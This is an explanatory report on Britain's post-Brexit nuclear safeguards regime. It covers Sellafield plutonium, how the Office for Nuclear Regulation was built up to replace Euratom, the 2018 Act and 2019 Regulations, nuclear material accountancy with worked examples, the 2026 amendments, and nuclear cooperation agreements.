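The policy covers only plutonium that Britain owns. The right of use had already determined which plutonium that was before title changed in 2020. Ownership now determines what will happen to each can. The Italian plutonium became part of the British-owned inventory when the NDA bought it, while the Japanese plutonium beside it is waiting to be made into fuel, and the Japanese government's report gives no date for its departure.

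Work on the British stock has begun with the easiest material. In December 2025 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *UK achieves first plutonium milestone* announced that Sellafield had turned a can of plutonium residue, a by-product of old manufacturing work, into a stable waste form. There are about 400 such cans, and a plant from the 1980s can process them. Most of the stock is oxide powder, which is more hazardous, and existing methods cannot process it. The government has allocated £154 million over five years to help develop a method that can.

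Meanwhile, Sellafield is building a retreatment plant to repack the stock. The plant is meant to process more than 30,000 packages and has 50 gloveboxes, sealed cabinets in which machines and staff can handle plutonium safely. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* reports that the gloveboxes have completed a year of trials and that the plant should start work in 2029. Sellafield has also placed a £45 million order for containment products for the plant. The plant will repack the plutonium in "100-year cans", as the Authority's *Sellafield awards contract to support plutonium repackaging* calls them.

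The NDA expects the full immobilisation programme to last many decades. It is still researching methods, and the government expects major construction to start only around the end of the decade. The Engineer's *Sellafield plutonium set for immobilisation* reported that Britain had not found a site for the repository when it decided to immobilise the plutonium. Throughout the programme, someone will have to account for the plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency will have stores to inspect.

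### The cameras and instruments

Euratom also owned much of the equipment its inspectors had used in Britain. If Euratom had removed it, the new British inspectorate would have had to replace it, and the record from cameras and seals at Sellafield might have had a gap. In its 2017 position paper, Britain raised the possibility of taking over the equipment and, World Nuclear News reported, asked for a common understanding of its fair value and the liabilities that came with it.

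Under Article 84 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*, the equipment listed in an annex became British property at the end of the transition period. Britain had to reimburse the EU for the equipment's value as recorded in the consolidated accounts for 2020, and took on all of Euratom's rights, liabilities and obligations connected with it. For an instrument that had spent years inside a plutonium plant, those liabilities could include the cost of disposing of it as radioactive waste.

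The article sets a method for calculating the payment but not the amount, because the accounts for 2020 did not yet exist when the two sides signed in January of that year. It is unclear what Britain eventually paid. Book value normally falls as equipment ages, so the bill may have been well below the cost of buying everything new. A hypothetical camera bought for £50,000 and written down evenly over ten years would have cost Britain £10,000 after eight, but Britain would have had to replace it fairly soon.

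## How was a replacement safeguards authority built in time?

Before the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) began recruiting in 2017, it had seven safeguards staff and only a supporting role in safeguards. It had made no plans before the referendum to take over Euratom's work. Mina Golshan, the ONR director responsible for building the new system, told a House of Lords hearing that this was because it had not been clear at the time that leaving the EU would also mean leaving Euratom (Select Committee on the European Union, *The Office for Nuclear Regulation’s Brexit preparedness*, 2018). She thought ONR had found out from an announcement in July 2017, although the government had disclosed its intention that January.

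Britain was due to leave Euratom on 29 March 2019. By then ONR needed legal powers, detailed regulations, trained inspectors and a database for the country's nuclear material accounts. It had to work on all of them at once because there was no time to do them in sequence.

### A lower target for the first day

In November 2017 Golshan told the Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that it would be "unrealistic" to expect a regime equivalent to Euratom's by March 2019. She planned to meet Britain's international obligations by exit day and to match Euratom's standard about two years later.

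The first target was lower because the IAEA requires less of a nuclear-weapon state than Euratom required of its members. ONR would have to report on the material at the facilities Britain had listed for the IAEA, support the IAEA's inspectors, and send reports to countries that had supplied nuclear items. This work depended mainly on a database and people who could run it. To match Euratom, ONR's own inspectors would also have to check the accounts of more sites. Golshan estimated that ONR needed 10 to 12 more inspectors for the first target and probably 20 to 25 for the second.

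Ministers adopted this plan gradually. Lord Krebs, who chaired the Lords hearing, recalled that the government had first promised to meet Euratom's standards on exit day, and later only international standards, with higher ones to follow. By July 2018 this two-step approach was official policy. BEIS's *Consultation on Draft Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018) proposed that ONR should meet international obligations "from day one of exit" and build up to equivalence "over time".

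British and EU negotiators agreed the terms of a transition period in March 2018, but the transition depended on a withdrawal agreement that might never come into force. ONR therefore continued to assume that it would have to take over on 29 March 2019, the first deadline.

### What the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 does

The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018, which has seven sections and a schedule, gave ONR its new powers. Its main provision, section 1, amends the Energy Act 2013, the law that governs ONR. It gives ONR three "nuclear safeguards purposes": to ensure that operators comply with new safeguards regulations, to ensure that Britain complies with its international safeguards agreements, and to develop any future safeguards obligations.

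Section 1 also lets ministers make those regulations to keep civil nuclear material, facilities and equipment available only for civil use, or to carry out an international agreement. The regulations can cover record-keeping, inspections, imports and exports, and the design of plants, and can make a breach a criminal offence. They cannot apply to anything done for defence purposes. Ministers must normally consult ONR before making the regulations, and can have ONR pay part of operators' compliance costs.

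Under the schedule, ONR's inspectors can enforce safeguards with improvement notices, which require an operator to correct a breach, but not with prohibition notices, which halt an activity. Paul Dicks, who managed the project at ONR, was apparently mistaken when he listed prohibition notices among the inspectors' powers at an appearance with Golshan about two weeks after the Act became law.

Section 2 lets ministers update cross-references in older laws, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Two older Acts and a set of regulations from 2004 cite individual articles of Britain's three-way agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, and those citations would have made no sense once a new agreement replaced it. According to the official explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, ministers cannot use this power to change the substance of what the older laws permit.

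Section 3 requires a minister to report to Parliament on progress every three months for a year. Section 4 deals with the possibility that new international agreements would not be ready by exit day. Both sections resulted from defeats in the House of Lords.

Ministers could make regulations under the Act from 26 October 2018, but the Act's new purposes for ONR did not take effect until 31 December 2020. BEIS consulted on draft regulations from July to September 2018, received 28 responses, and sent a revised draft to Parliament in November. Ministers made the 2019 Regulations on 7 February 2019, seven weeks before the planned exit.

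### What the House of Lords changed

The government lost two votes on the bill in the House of Lords on 20 March 2018. *UK Government defeated by Lords over EU nuclear cooperation* (Mairs, 2018) gives the result of the first as 265 to 194. Peers did not want Britain to leave Euratom on the day it left the EU unless a replacement was in place. Their amendment would have required the government to ask for the withdrawal to be suspended while any necessary agreement was missing. Its supporters feared a "cliff edge", at which the old agreements would lapse before the new ones existed, disrupting nuclear trade.

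Richard Harrington, the energy minister, told the Commons that the amendment would not work as drafted (Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill* (2018)). The amendment referred to Euratom agreements to which Britain was a party, but Euratom itself was the party to the nuclear cooperation agreements. It also covered agreements that were not needed for trade to continue. John Woodcock, an independent MP whose constituency included a nuclear shipyard town, accused Harrington of nit-picking.

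Harrington's objections were sound, but his replacement also changed the substance of the Lords' version. Under section 4, if any of Britain's new agreements with the IAEA, Australia, Canada, Japan or the United States is unsigned 28 days before exit, and nobody has arranged for the corresponding Euratom agreement to continue, the minister must ask the European Council to keep the Euratom agreement in effect for Britain. The request covers only the missing agreements, whereas the Lords had wanted to suspend the withdrawal itself. The new agreements need only be signed, not in force. The minister also does not have to make the request if, in the minister's opinion, arrangements will be made before exit day. The EU could have refused under either version.

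Alan Whitehead, Labour's spokesman, preferred the original because he had heard of no "plan B" in case the treaties were late. Peers considered the replacement on 6 June (Hansard's *Commons Amendment* (2018)), and both Houses then agreed on the text (UK Parliament's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill returns to the Lords* (2018)). The bill became law on 26 June. At the hearing with Golshan two weeks later, Viscount Hanworth was still struggling with what he called "this impossible text".

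On the original timetable, the government would have passed the test by only eight days. For an exit on 29 March 2019, the test would have fallen on 2 March. Japan, the last of the five partners to settle its position, did so by an exchange of notes on 22 February.

Peers won the second vote by 244 to 194 and secured more regular reporting to Parliament. BEIS had already promised voluntary updates. The first, *Quarterly Update to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2018), came out in March, and the second followed two days after the bill became law. The Act made reporting mandatory, but it required only four reports and set no deadline for publishing them. The last one covered the period to 26 June 2019 and came out on 5 November, though BEIS had planned to publish it in July. The Act required no report on the final 18 months before ONR took over.

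The other changes came from the Lords committee that examines powers given to ministers. The bill had let ministers decide by regulation which activities counted as civil, and the committee wanted a definition in the bill itself. The government added one and gave up the power. The committee also wanted the power in section 2 to expire after two years. The government accepted a limit but set it at five years, to allow for a transition period. A two-year limit starting in 2018 would have expired before the transition period ended.

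### Inspectors, accountants and a database

Golshan's evidence and the reports to Parliament show how the work progressed. "Officers" in the table are people employed as safeguards inspectors or in training for the role.

| Date | Safeguards officers | Reporting database |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 11, after four joined the original seven | Proof of concept nearly complete |
| March 2018 | 13, all in training | Not yet under contract |
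| July 2018 | 14 | Under development |
| October 2018 | 14 | On schedule for testing by the end of the year |
| February 2019 | 16, plus four nuclear material accountants | Tested and being readied for use |
| March 2019 | Not reported | Three months of parallel running complete |

Recruitment started slowly, partly because ONR waited for the bill to pass its second reading in the Commons before it began a second campaign. By March 2018, 112 people had applied in two campaigns and six had accepted jobs. Until the bill became law, the ministry paid for the preparations with advances from the Contingencies Fund, the government's reserve for urgent spending.

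BEIS and ONR each reported that recruitment was on target, but the target changed over time. In November 2017 Golshan wanted to add 10 to 12 inspectors to the original seven, for a total of 17 to 19. In March 2018 BEIS said the minimum for meeting international obligations was nine, and in July Golshan described the target as "around 14". ONR had 16 officers in February 2019, which was more than both later figures but fewer than Golshan's first estimate. It had also estimated that it needed a team of 20 to 25, including accountants and reporting specialists. Its 16 officers and four accountants made a team of 20, the bottom of that range.

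Recruits become inspectors by earning a warrant, which gives them legal powers to enter premises, investigate and take enforcement action. Trainees learned the law and ONR's procedures and worked alongside experienced inspectors, and the IAEA was due to train them in November 2018. The small group of experienced staff came under pressure because they had to teach the trainees as well as do their own work. ONR was prepared to bring in safety inspectors to help if too few trainees qualified in time.

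Golshan expected the training to take 12 to 18 months. On that estimate, a recruit who started in summer 2018 would not have qualified before summer 2019, so probably only some of the 16 had warrants by exit day. On 25 February 2019 the Office for Nuclear Regulation announced in *Regulating safeguards post Brexit* (2019) that it had enough warranted inspectors to meet international obligations. It did not say how many it had, but the ministry's minimum was nine.

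The database, called the Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System, had a worse start. It was meant to process operators' accounts and produce the reports that Britain owed the IAEA and supplier countries. ONR missed its date for completing the procurement. Sky News then obtained the project's risk register, which listed several items as red and the missed milestone as "irretrievably lost". Questions at the Lords hearing indicate that funding was also listed as red.

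Golshan explained that the colours reflected the likelihood and impact of each risk. At the hearing on 11 July 2018, Dicks reported that no red risks remained. ONR had reviewed the register only the day before, which might suggest that the review was timed for the hearing, but the known problems had been dealt with: ONR had awarded the database contract on 25 May, as BEIS's second *Quarterly Update* (2018) reported, and the Treasury had approved the funding. Dicks could not say whether the funding risk was now amber or green. ONR did not routinely publish the register, so there is no public series of ratings to compare with the progress reports.

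The supplier, Axis 12, worked with NAC International, which had experience of national nuclear accounting (BEIS's *Report to Parliament on the Government’s Progress on the UK’s Exit* (2018)). This reassured peers, who had worried that ONR had ordered something untried. ONR also prepared to do the calculations by hand if the software failed. By February 2019 it had tested that fallback and trained staff to use it, according to BEIS's second statutory report (2019).

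From January to March 2019, ONR ran the new system alongside Euratom's, processing reports from industry and producing the declarations that Britain would have to submit to the IAEA after exit. BEIS's third statutory report (2019) judged that ONR had completed them "to time and quality". The trial is the best evidence that the accounting worked, but it provides little evidence of whether the new inspectors could verify those accounts on site.

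The verdict also came from the ministry that had paid for the system. Viscount Hanworth had asked who would check that ONR was competent. Golshan answered that the IAEA does not validate national systems and that ONR issues warrants to its own inspectors, as regulators elsewhere do. Yet when Baroness Sheehan asked whether the IAEA had approved Britain's new domestic arrangements, Golshan said yes. The IAEA had accepted two agreements on Britain's obligations in June 2018, but it had not certified that ONR was ready to meet them.

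### What the delays contributed

In March 2019 the government considered itself ready to leave Euratom with or without a deal. If Britain had left without a deal that month, ONR would have taken over with enough staff and software to meet the country's international obligations, but its regime would not have been equivalent to Euratom's. Under Golshan's plan, that gap could have lasted until 2021.

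The extensions to the exit date and then the transition period postponed the handover by 21 months. Euratom's inspectors kept working in Britain during that time, and ONR supported their visits while it built its own regime. Golshan had asked for a similar arrangement in 2017 so that her inspectors could learn "the mechanics of verification" from Euratom's. She had also doubted that Britain could get the same service after leaving Euratom, but it did during the transition period.

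It also gave the two targets the same deadline. BEIS's fourth statutory report (2019) gave the end of December 2020 as the date for reaching equivalence, and ONR was now due to take charge on that date too. ONR had begun working towards equivalence only in the spring of 2019, so it had about 21 months for a job that Golshan had expected to take two years. If ONR finished on time, Britain would no longer have to start with a weaker regime and improve it later.

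### Which warnings came true

In December 2017 the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee called it "highly doubtful" that Britain could deliver safeguards to Euratom's standards by March 2019, in a report quoted by the trade publication New Power. ONR had said much the same a month earlier. The committee was right, because in February 2019 ONR still described matching those standards as work for after exit, and its guidance for inspectors was still a draft.

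The committee's "very real doubts" about readiness proved too pessimistic for the lower target, at least on the government's evidence. Harrington had told the committee that there was "plenty of time" to recruit inspectors, but gave no firm guarantee, according to NucNet's *UK Could Experience Difficulties In Recruiting Nuclear Inspectors, BBC Says*. ONR did recruit enough inspectors, but had little to spare.

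The unions' warnings are harder to judge. In March 2018 Prospect complained in *Euratom update fails to address key concern on nuclear* that ministers had given no evidence that staffing would be sufficient or that they had plans for delays. The criticism was fair at the time, since ONR still lacked a database contract and a full set of recruits, though it later dealt with both problems. Justin Bowden of the GMB union went further, saying the Euratom crisis risked "collapsing the UK's entire nuclear industry". The industry did not collapse, but the abrupt exit people feared did not happen either.

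Sources disagreed most about how long it took to train an inspector. Smith, writing for the Institute for Government, estimated that training took five years and that ONR needed 20 more inspectors to run a regime similar to Euratom's. Sky News reported the same five-year figure from parliamentary sources. If inspectors had needed five years to earn a warrant, ONR could not have had enough of them by February 2019. Golshan's estimate of 12 to 18 months was much closer to the actual time.

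The two estimates may measure different things, however. Sky's sources meant training an inspector "fully", while Golshan said that newly warranted inspectors would still work with some support. Smith had also warned that time might run out unless Britain got a transition period, and Britain got one. Even so, the four people who had joined ONR by November 2017 had little more than three years' experience there when it took over from Euratom.

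## How does Britain now account for its nuclear material?

At 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) replaced Euratom's accounting rules in Britain. Every operator then had 15 days to send ONR an opening inventory of its civil nuclear material. The British rules kept Euratom's material balance areas, monthly reports, annual stocktakes and, at first, its design questionnaire. They added a requirement for operators to write an accountancy and control plan, and ONR began receiving and checking the accounts itself. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 changed the questionnaire and several deadlines but not the basic method.

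### From the drawing board to the ledger

Under the 2019 Regulations, a company that wants to build a plant for turning plutonium powder into reactor fuel, for example, must tell ONR about the design as soon as it decides to build. It must send the final design at least 200 days before construction starts, and a description of the plant as built at least 200 days before the first plutonium arrives.

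The company does this by filling in a questionnaire about what the plant will do, how it will measure its material and how accurate the measurements will be. Early notice is useful because a weighing point is much easier to add to a drawing than to a finished plutonium plant. Once the plant is built, inspectors can compare it with the declared design.

The company also proposes how to divide the plant into material balance areas. The powder store might be one area and the production line another. According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, ONR agrees the division with the operator and then with the IAEA.

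The boundaries between areas affect what ONR can see in the accounts. If a worker carries a can from the store to the production line, the company must report the transfer. If the worker moves it to another shelf in the store, the company records the move but does not report it. Larger areas therefore mean less paperwork but make it harder to tell where a loss occurred.

Within each area, the company accounts for its material in batches. A batch is a quantity it handles as a unit and can describe with one set of measurements, such as a can of powder of known weight and composition. The accounts are in grams, with separate entries for plutonium, thorium, natural uranium, depleted uranium, uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, and uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more.

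The company keeps two sets of records. Its operating records contain the original evidence, such as weighings, laboratory results and instrument calibrations. Its accounting records are a ledger it draws up from that evidence. An inspector who doubts a figure in a report can trace it through the ledger to the original evidence.

A reactor needs a different method because nobody can weigh the plutonium forming inside its fuel. The operator calculates how much plutonium has formed and how much uranium the reactor has used up, and reports both amounts by the day the fuel leaves the reactor's balance area.

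Operators send ONR an inventory change report for each area within 15 days of the end of every month. If nothing has moved, they still send a report that carries forward the previous balance, so ONR can tell a month with no changes from a missing report. They must give advance notice of larger imports and exports. They must also send a special report as soon as they believe they may have lost material, or if its containment has changed so that someone could remove it without permission.

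### The annual stocktake

The ledger shows what should be in each area. The operator must take a physical inventory every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between inventories, to find out what is actually there. It gives ONR a provisional date by 30 September of the year before and confirms the date at least 40 days in advance.

ONR expects the operator to stop moving material during the stocktake and to leave as little as possible in the process equipment. Staff then identify and count every item, and measure or estimate how much nuclear material it contains. Within 15 days the operator sends ONR a list of every batch and a material balance report, which compares the measured stock with the ledger.

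Inspectors can watch the stocktake, but ONR thinks a visit soon afterwards is likely to be more useful, because the reports may have arrived by then and the inspectors will not be in the way. They can pick items from the operator's list and ask to see them or have them weighed. They cannot wait too long, because normal movements of material will soon make the list out of date.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation says it sent the IAEA more than a thousand accounting reports in 2025. They contained about 500,000 lines of data, or roughly 7,500 for each of Britain's 67 material balance areas, excluding small holders. Twelve monthly reports for each area would make 804. A stocktake in the middle of a month normally adds three documents, because the operator splits that month's report in two and also sends a list of the stock and a balance report. One such stocktake in each area would bring the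 total to 1,005, which is consistent with the regulator's figure.

### What if two kilograms are missing?

Suppose the fuel plant's production line had 1,000 kg of plutonium at the last stocktake. Over the following year it received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg, and at the next stocktake the company measured 1,048 kg.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 |
| Receipts | +200 |
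| Shipments | −150 |
| Book stock | 1,050 |
| Measured stock | 1,048 |
| Material unaccounted for | −2 |

The last figure is the measured stock minus the book stock, so a shortage is negative. A plant that handles powder should expect a small discrepancy almost every year, because some powder may stick to the inside of pipes and no scales are perfectly accurate. A good inspector would be suspicious of a plant that always reported exactly zero. A shortage of 2 kg of plutonium therefore does not mean that anyone has stolen it.

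Whether 2 kg matters depends first on how accurate the measurements were. Assume, for illustration, that each of the four measured quantities has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent. The standard deviation describes the typical size of the error. Since independent errors partly cancel out, we combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

0.001 × √(1,000² + 200² + 150² + 1,048²) ≈ 1.47 kg

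The missing 2 kg is about 1.4 times this figure. If the errors follow a normal distribution and no plutonium has left the plant, chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least that large, in either direction, about one year in six.

ONR's guide treats it as good practice for operators to investigate any discrepancy greater than two standard deviations. Above three, inspectors should ask the operator to explain the cause. The same 2 kg could therefore lead to quite different responses in plants with better instruments:

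| Error in each measurement | Standard deviation of the balance | Size of the 2 kg shortage | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.47 kg | 1.4 standard deviations | None on statistical grounds |
| 0.05% | 0.73 kg | 2.7 standard deviations | Operator investigates |
| 0.03% | 0.44 kg | 4.5 standard deviations | Operator investigates and ONR asks for an explanation |

This gives a dishonest operator a reason to exaggerate its measurement errors, since a larger error makes a loss look less significant. Inspectors are therefore supposed to compare the claimed errors with the IAEA's International Target Values, which give the accuracy that good practice can achieve with each measurement technique. An operator that cannot meet these values has to give a technical justification.

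Comparing a shortage with the measurement error shows whether it is surprising. To judge whether it is dangerous, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the missing 2 kg is a quarter of a significant quantity. An 8 kg shortage at the imaginary plant would be more than five standard deviations even with the least accurate instruments in the table, so the annual balance would almost certainly reveal it.

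A plant with ten times as much material and the same percentage errors would have a standard deviation of 14.7 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would look like ordinary measurement error. Large powder plants therefore also need seals and cameras. Most of Sellafield's plutonium is easier to account for, because it is in cans that staff can count.

A thief might take 2 kg a year for four years. In the plant with 0.1 per cent errors, no single year's shortage would stand out, but the four-year total would. Each closing measurement is also the next year's opening measurement, so the errors in the measurements between the first and the last cancel out when an inspector adds the balances together. With the same receipts and shipments each year, the standard deviation of the four-year total is about 1.6 kg, and the missing 8 kg is nearly five times that.

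However, the calculation assumes that errors are random. Scales that always overstate deliveries would also produce a growing apparent shortage, even if nothing had been stolen. The 2019 Regulations therefore require operators to record estimates of both random and systematic errors.

### A plan that binds the company that wrote it

The main change from Euratom's rules is the accountancy and control plan, in which the operator sets out how it will measure, track and record its material, and what it will do about discrepancies. The operator sends the plan to ONR and is then legally bound to follow it. Failure to do so is a criminal offence with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, although ONR treats prosecution as a last resort.

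Suppose the fuel company writes in its plan that it will check its scales against reference weights every Monday. The Regulations do not require weekly checks, but once they are in the plan, the company breaks the law if it misses one, even if the scales are accurate. ONR can excuse a missed check by telling the company in writing that the lapse is unlikely to harm the safeguards system.

The company can also change its plan. It needs ONR's consent only for parts that ONR has formally approved, and ONR expects to approve plans only in rare cases. It can change the rest and send ONR a copy.

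A company that writes its own rules has an incentive to promise very little. The main protection against this is a separate duty to maintain an accounting and control system that is appropriate for the plant and proportionate to its activities. ONR judges the system against published expectations, which cover areas such as leadership, measurement, tracking and the evaluation of material balances. A company with tonnes of plutonium powder could not satisfy ONR with a plan written for a university laboratory, even if it followed the plan exactly.

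The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero is now the ministry responsible for safeguards. Its *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) describes the regulations as a move from prescribed procedures to outcomes. A prescriptive rule might require every plant to check its scales weekly. Under an outcome-based rule, each plant must know accurately how much material it has, and it decides how often to check its scales to achieve that. This suits an industry with very different facilities, but it leaves more room for operators and inspectors to disagree about what is good enough.

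That disagreement came up again when the government proposed adding "adequate number of staff" to the components of an accounting system. Several operators objected that the wording was not prescriptive enough for them to know whether they had complied. The government replied that operators were best placed to decide how many people they needed, as they already did for safety and security, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026). Operators have also complained about how much work the plans involve.

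The regime is only partly outcome-based. Operators must still use prescribed forms and codes and submit their accounting reports by fixed deadlines. In 2023 DESNZ recommended moving the forms and the list of system components out of the Regulations and into guidance that ONR could update, but the 2026 amendments kept both in the Regulations.

ONR can also impose detailed rules, known as particular safeguard provisions, on an individual facility. They can specify its balance areas, for instance, or how often it takes stock. ONR had never used this power by the time of the 2023 review. It now expects to do so mainly where the IAEA has agreed special arrangements for a facility, so that the operator is legally required to follow them.

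ONR relies more on the operator's own system than Euratom did. It has the power to measure material, apply seals and make operators install monitoring equipment, but according to its guide, it does not expect to use its own equipment routinely to check compliance. Inspectors focus on whether the operator's measurements and records are reliable, and can test them by sampling the stock.

### Universities, hospitals and a ton of uranium

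The 2019 Regulations allow a lighter regime for facilities with less than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. These might include a university that keeps a ton of natural uranium for research, or a hospital that has depleted uranium as radiation shielding. Full monthly accounts for such places would be a lot of work for little benefit.

This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to being usable in a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the operator multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kg at 20 per cent counts as one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2² = 1). Thorium and less enriched uranium have fixed multipliers.

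| Material | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4%, typical of reactor fuel | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg |
| Thorium, or depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 20,000 kg |

Small holders of nuclear material can apply to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for reduced reporting, and ONR has 60 days to decide. Reactors, separate storage installations and plants that convert, enrich, fabricate or reprocess material cannot qualify, however little they hold. Approved holders no longer send the standard monthly reports or the full annual balance. They must still take stock every year, send ONR the results within 30 days and report changes in a simpler format that ONR specifies. They also need an accountancy and control plan, though it can be much simpler than a large plant's.

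In 2025 the Office for Nuclear Regulation regulated more than 130 small facilities, mostly universities, research centres and small businesses. That was nearly twice the number of material balance areas at the larger sites.

Some holders are exempt altogether. A school can keep up to 0.01 effective kilograms of unenriched uranium or thorium, which equals 100 kg of natural uranium. The Regulations also exempt products with a non-nuclear use if nobody could in practice recover the nuclear material from them, such as uranium counterweights in aircraft.

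### Britain's agreements with the IAEA

Britain signed a new voluntary offer agreement and an additional protocol with the IAEA on 7 June 2018. Both entered into force on 31 December 2020, as the Arms Control Association's *UK Finalizes New Safeguards* (2021) reported. The IAEA published the agreement as INFCIRC/951 and the protocol as an addendum. The earlier agreement, which had included Euratom, ended when the new one began, so IAEA coverage continued without a gap.

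The preamble to the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024) says that Britain, which has nuclear weapons, made this offer to show countries without them that safeguards would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. Foreign competitors would have had good reason to complain if British companies had escaped inspection altogether.

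As under the earlier agreement, the IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect from a list Britain provides, and Britain can withdraw facilities or material for national security reasons. Britain must also maintain a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, which the IAEA checks at the chosen facilities with its own measurements and observations. If the IAEA cannot verify that material there has stayed in civil use, its Board of Governors can call on Britain to correct the problem. If Britain does not, the Board can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

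In 2025 the IAEA carried out 31 inspections at the four facilities it had designated, which were on two sites. These facilities are a small part of the British industry, but the agreement directs the IAEA to concentrate on the stages at which nuclear material could most easily be made into a weapon.

Plutonium moved from a designated store at Sellafield to one that was not designated would drop out of the IAEA's inspections, even if it never left the site. Sellafield plans to repack its plutonium and put it in a newer building, the Sellafield Product and Residue Store. Britain and the IAEA have therefore agreed to designate that store when the repacking plant starts work, so that the amount of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards does not fall. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gave 2028 as the starting date, while the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimated 2029.

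The IAEA's accounts do not exactly match the site records because British law and the agreement have different reporting requirements, so ONR has to convert the operators' reports into the IAEA's format. ONR has been helping the IAEA to understand the differences. They do not imply that material is missing, but they make it harder for an inspector to check one set of figures against the other.

Under the additional protocol, which covers more than stocks of nuclear material, ONR sends the IAEA an annual declaration and quarterly reports on exports. Outside the protocol, ONR reports each year on Britain's holdings of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and on neptunium and americium, two other elements that form in reactors. It also prepares reports for the countries that supply Britain's nuclear industry.

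### What changed in July 2026

The 2023 review found that some deadlines in the 2019 Regulations did not fit Britain's obligations to the IAEA. Operators had 30 days to tell ONR about a change to a plant's design, but Britain also had only 30 days to tell the IAEA, so an operator could obey British law and still leave ONR no time to check the information before passing it on.

Exports had a similar problem. Operators had to notify ONR at least seven days before packing the material, while Britain had to notify the IAEA at least ten days before the material left the last facility. If an operator gave the minimum notice and shipped the material the day after packing it, ONR would receive the notification only eight days before shipment, too late for Britain to meet the IAEA deadline.

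The government consulted on changes from 29 August to 24 October 2025 and received 13 responses, eight of them from site operators. Most respondents broadly supported the proposals, but many objected to the new deadlines. Operators said they needed time for internal approval and could not always plan changes far ahead. The government compromised on most of the dates:

| Duty | 2019 rule | Proposed in 2025 | Final rule |
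|---|---|---|---|
| Report a design change | Within 30 days | Within 15 days | Within 23 days |
| Send an amended accountancy and control plan | Within 30 days | Within 15 days | Within 23 days |
| Notify an export before packing | At least 7 days | At least 15 days | At least 13 days |
| Notify an import before unpacking | At least 4 days | At least 9 days | At least 7 days |
| Keep operating and accounting records | 5 years | 30 years | 30 years |

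Under the final rule, ONR has one working week to check an operator's submission on a design change and ask for corrections. Operators must keep records for longer, but they do not have to recreate any they had already destroyed.

The amendments also replace Euratom's design questionnaire with the IAEA's version. The UK government had proposed a two-year changeover but extended it to three after operators said they would have to retrain staff and collect new information. Existing plants continue to report design changes on the old form for the first year, then use the new one. By July 2029 every facility should have submitted the IAEA version.

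An operator that converts a plant to a different purpose, such as turning a fuel factory into a store, must now submit design information at three stages, much as it would for a new plant. The 2019 Regulations had no clear procedure for major conversions. ONR can also amend or withdraw the special rules it imposes on a facility, and an operator that breaks them now commits an offence. The original Regulations required operators to follow these rules but, through an oversight, set no penalty for breaking them.

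Operators no longer have to send a special report when they find more nuclear material than they expected, because the IAEA does not require one. They still have to tell ONR through its ordinary incident procedure.

ONR published new guidance for operators in August 2026, according to its *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026). The government left some larger questions, including how to regulate nuclear material in waste, for its next review of the Regulations in 2028.

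## Which agreements keep nuclear trade going?

The accounts that British operators send to ONR must show how much nuclear material each site holds and which foreign governments have attached conditions to it under nuclear cooperation agreements.

The UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024) lists eleven British agreements. Britain made six of them in its own name between 1985 and 2015, while it was a member of Euratom. These are with China, South Korea, Russia, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and India. Britain also had its own agreement with Japan, but that one assumed Euratom applied safeguards in Britain. The other four, with the United States, Australia, Canada and Euratom, are new.

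Most countries will trade in nuclear goods without a nuclear cooperation agreement. In its May 2019 progress report, the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy (BEIS) told Parliament that Britain had concluded every agreement it needed for trade to continue. By then Britain had agreements in place with the United States, Australia, Canada and Japan, but no cooperation agreement with Euratom. BEIS evidently regarded those four agreements as essential and one with Euratom as desirable.

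### Conditions that travel with the material

A typical agreement limits the goods to peaceful use and puts nuclear material under safeguards. The receiving country must account for the goods, protect them physically, and in some cases ask the supplier before passing them to a third country. Some agreements also require the supplier's consent before anyone enriches the uranium to a high level or reprocesses the used fuel.

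These conditions can also apply to material that the supplier never exported. Under the British agreement with the United States (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2018), they cover any plutonium produced with transferred equipment. If a British power station had an American reactor vessel supplied under the agreement, American conditions would apply to the plutonium in its spent fuel, even if all the uranium had come from Kazakhstan.

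Goods do not come under an agreement automatically. A British company that wants to export a reactor pump, for example, must apply for an export licence whether or not there is an agreement. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) may then ask the government of the buyer's country to accept the pump as subject to the agreement between the two countries. If that government accepts, DESNZ tells it when the pump has left, and the government confirms when the pump has arrived. The pump often goes on an inventory that both governments keep. Where no agreement applies, DESNZ can ask the other government for a one-off assurance instead.

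The conditions apply until the goods are properly transferred to another country or become unusable for nuclear purposes, or until the two governments agree to release them.

### One consignment of Australian uranium

This is harder to apply to uranium than to pumps. A pump has a serial number, but once an enrichment plant has mixed uranium from two mines, nobody can tell which atoms came from which mine. Governments therefore track a quantity of uranium in the accounts rather than particular atoms.

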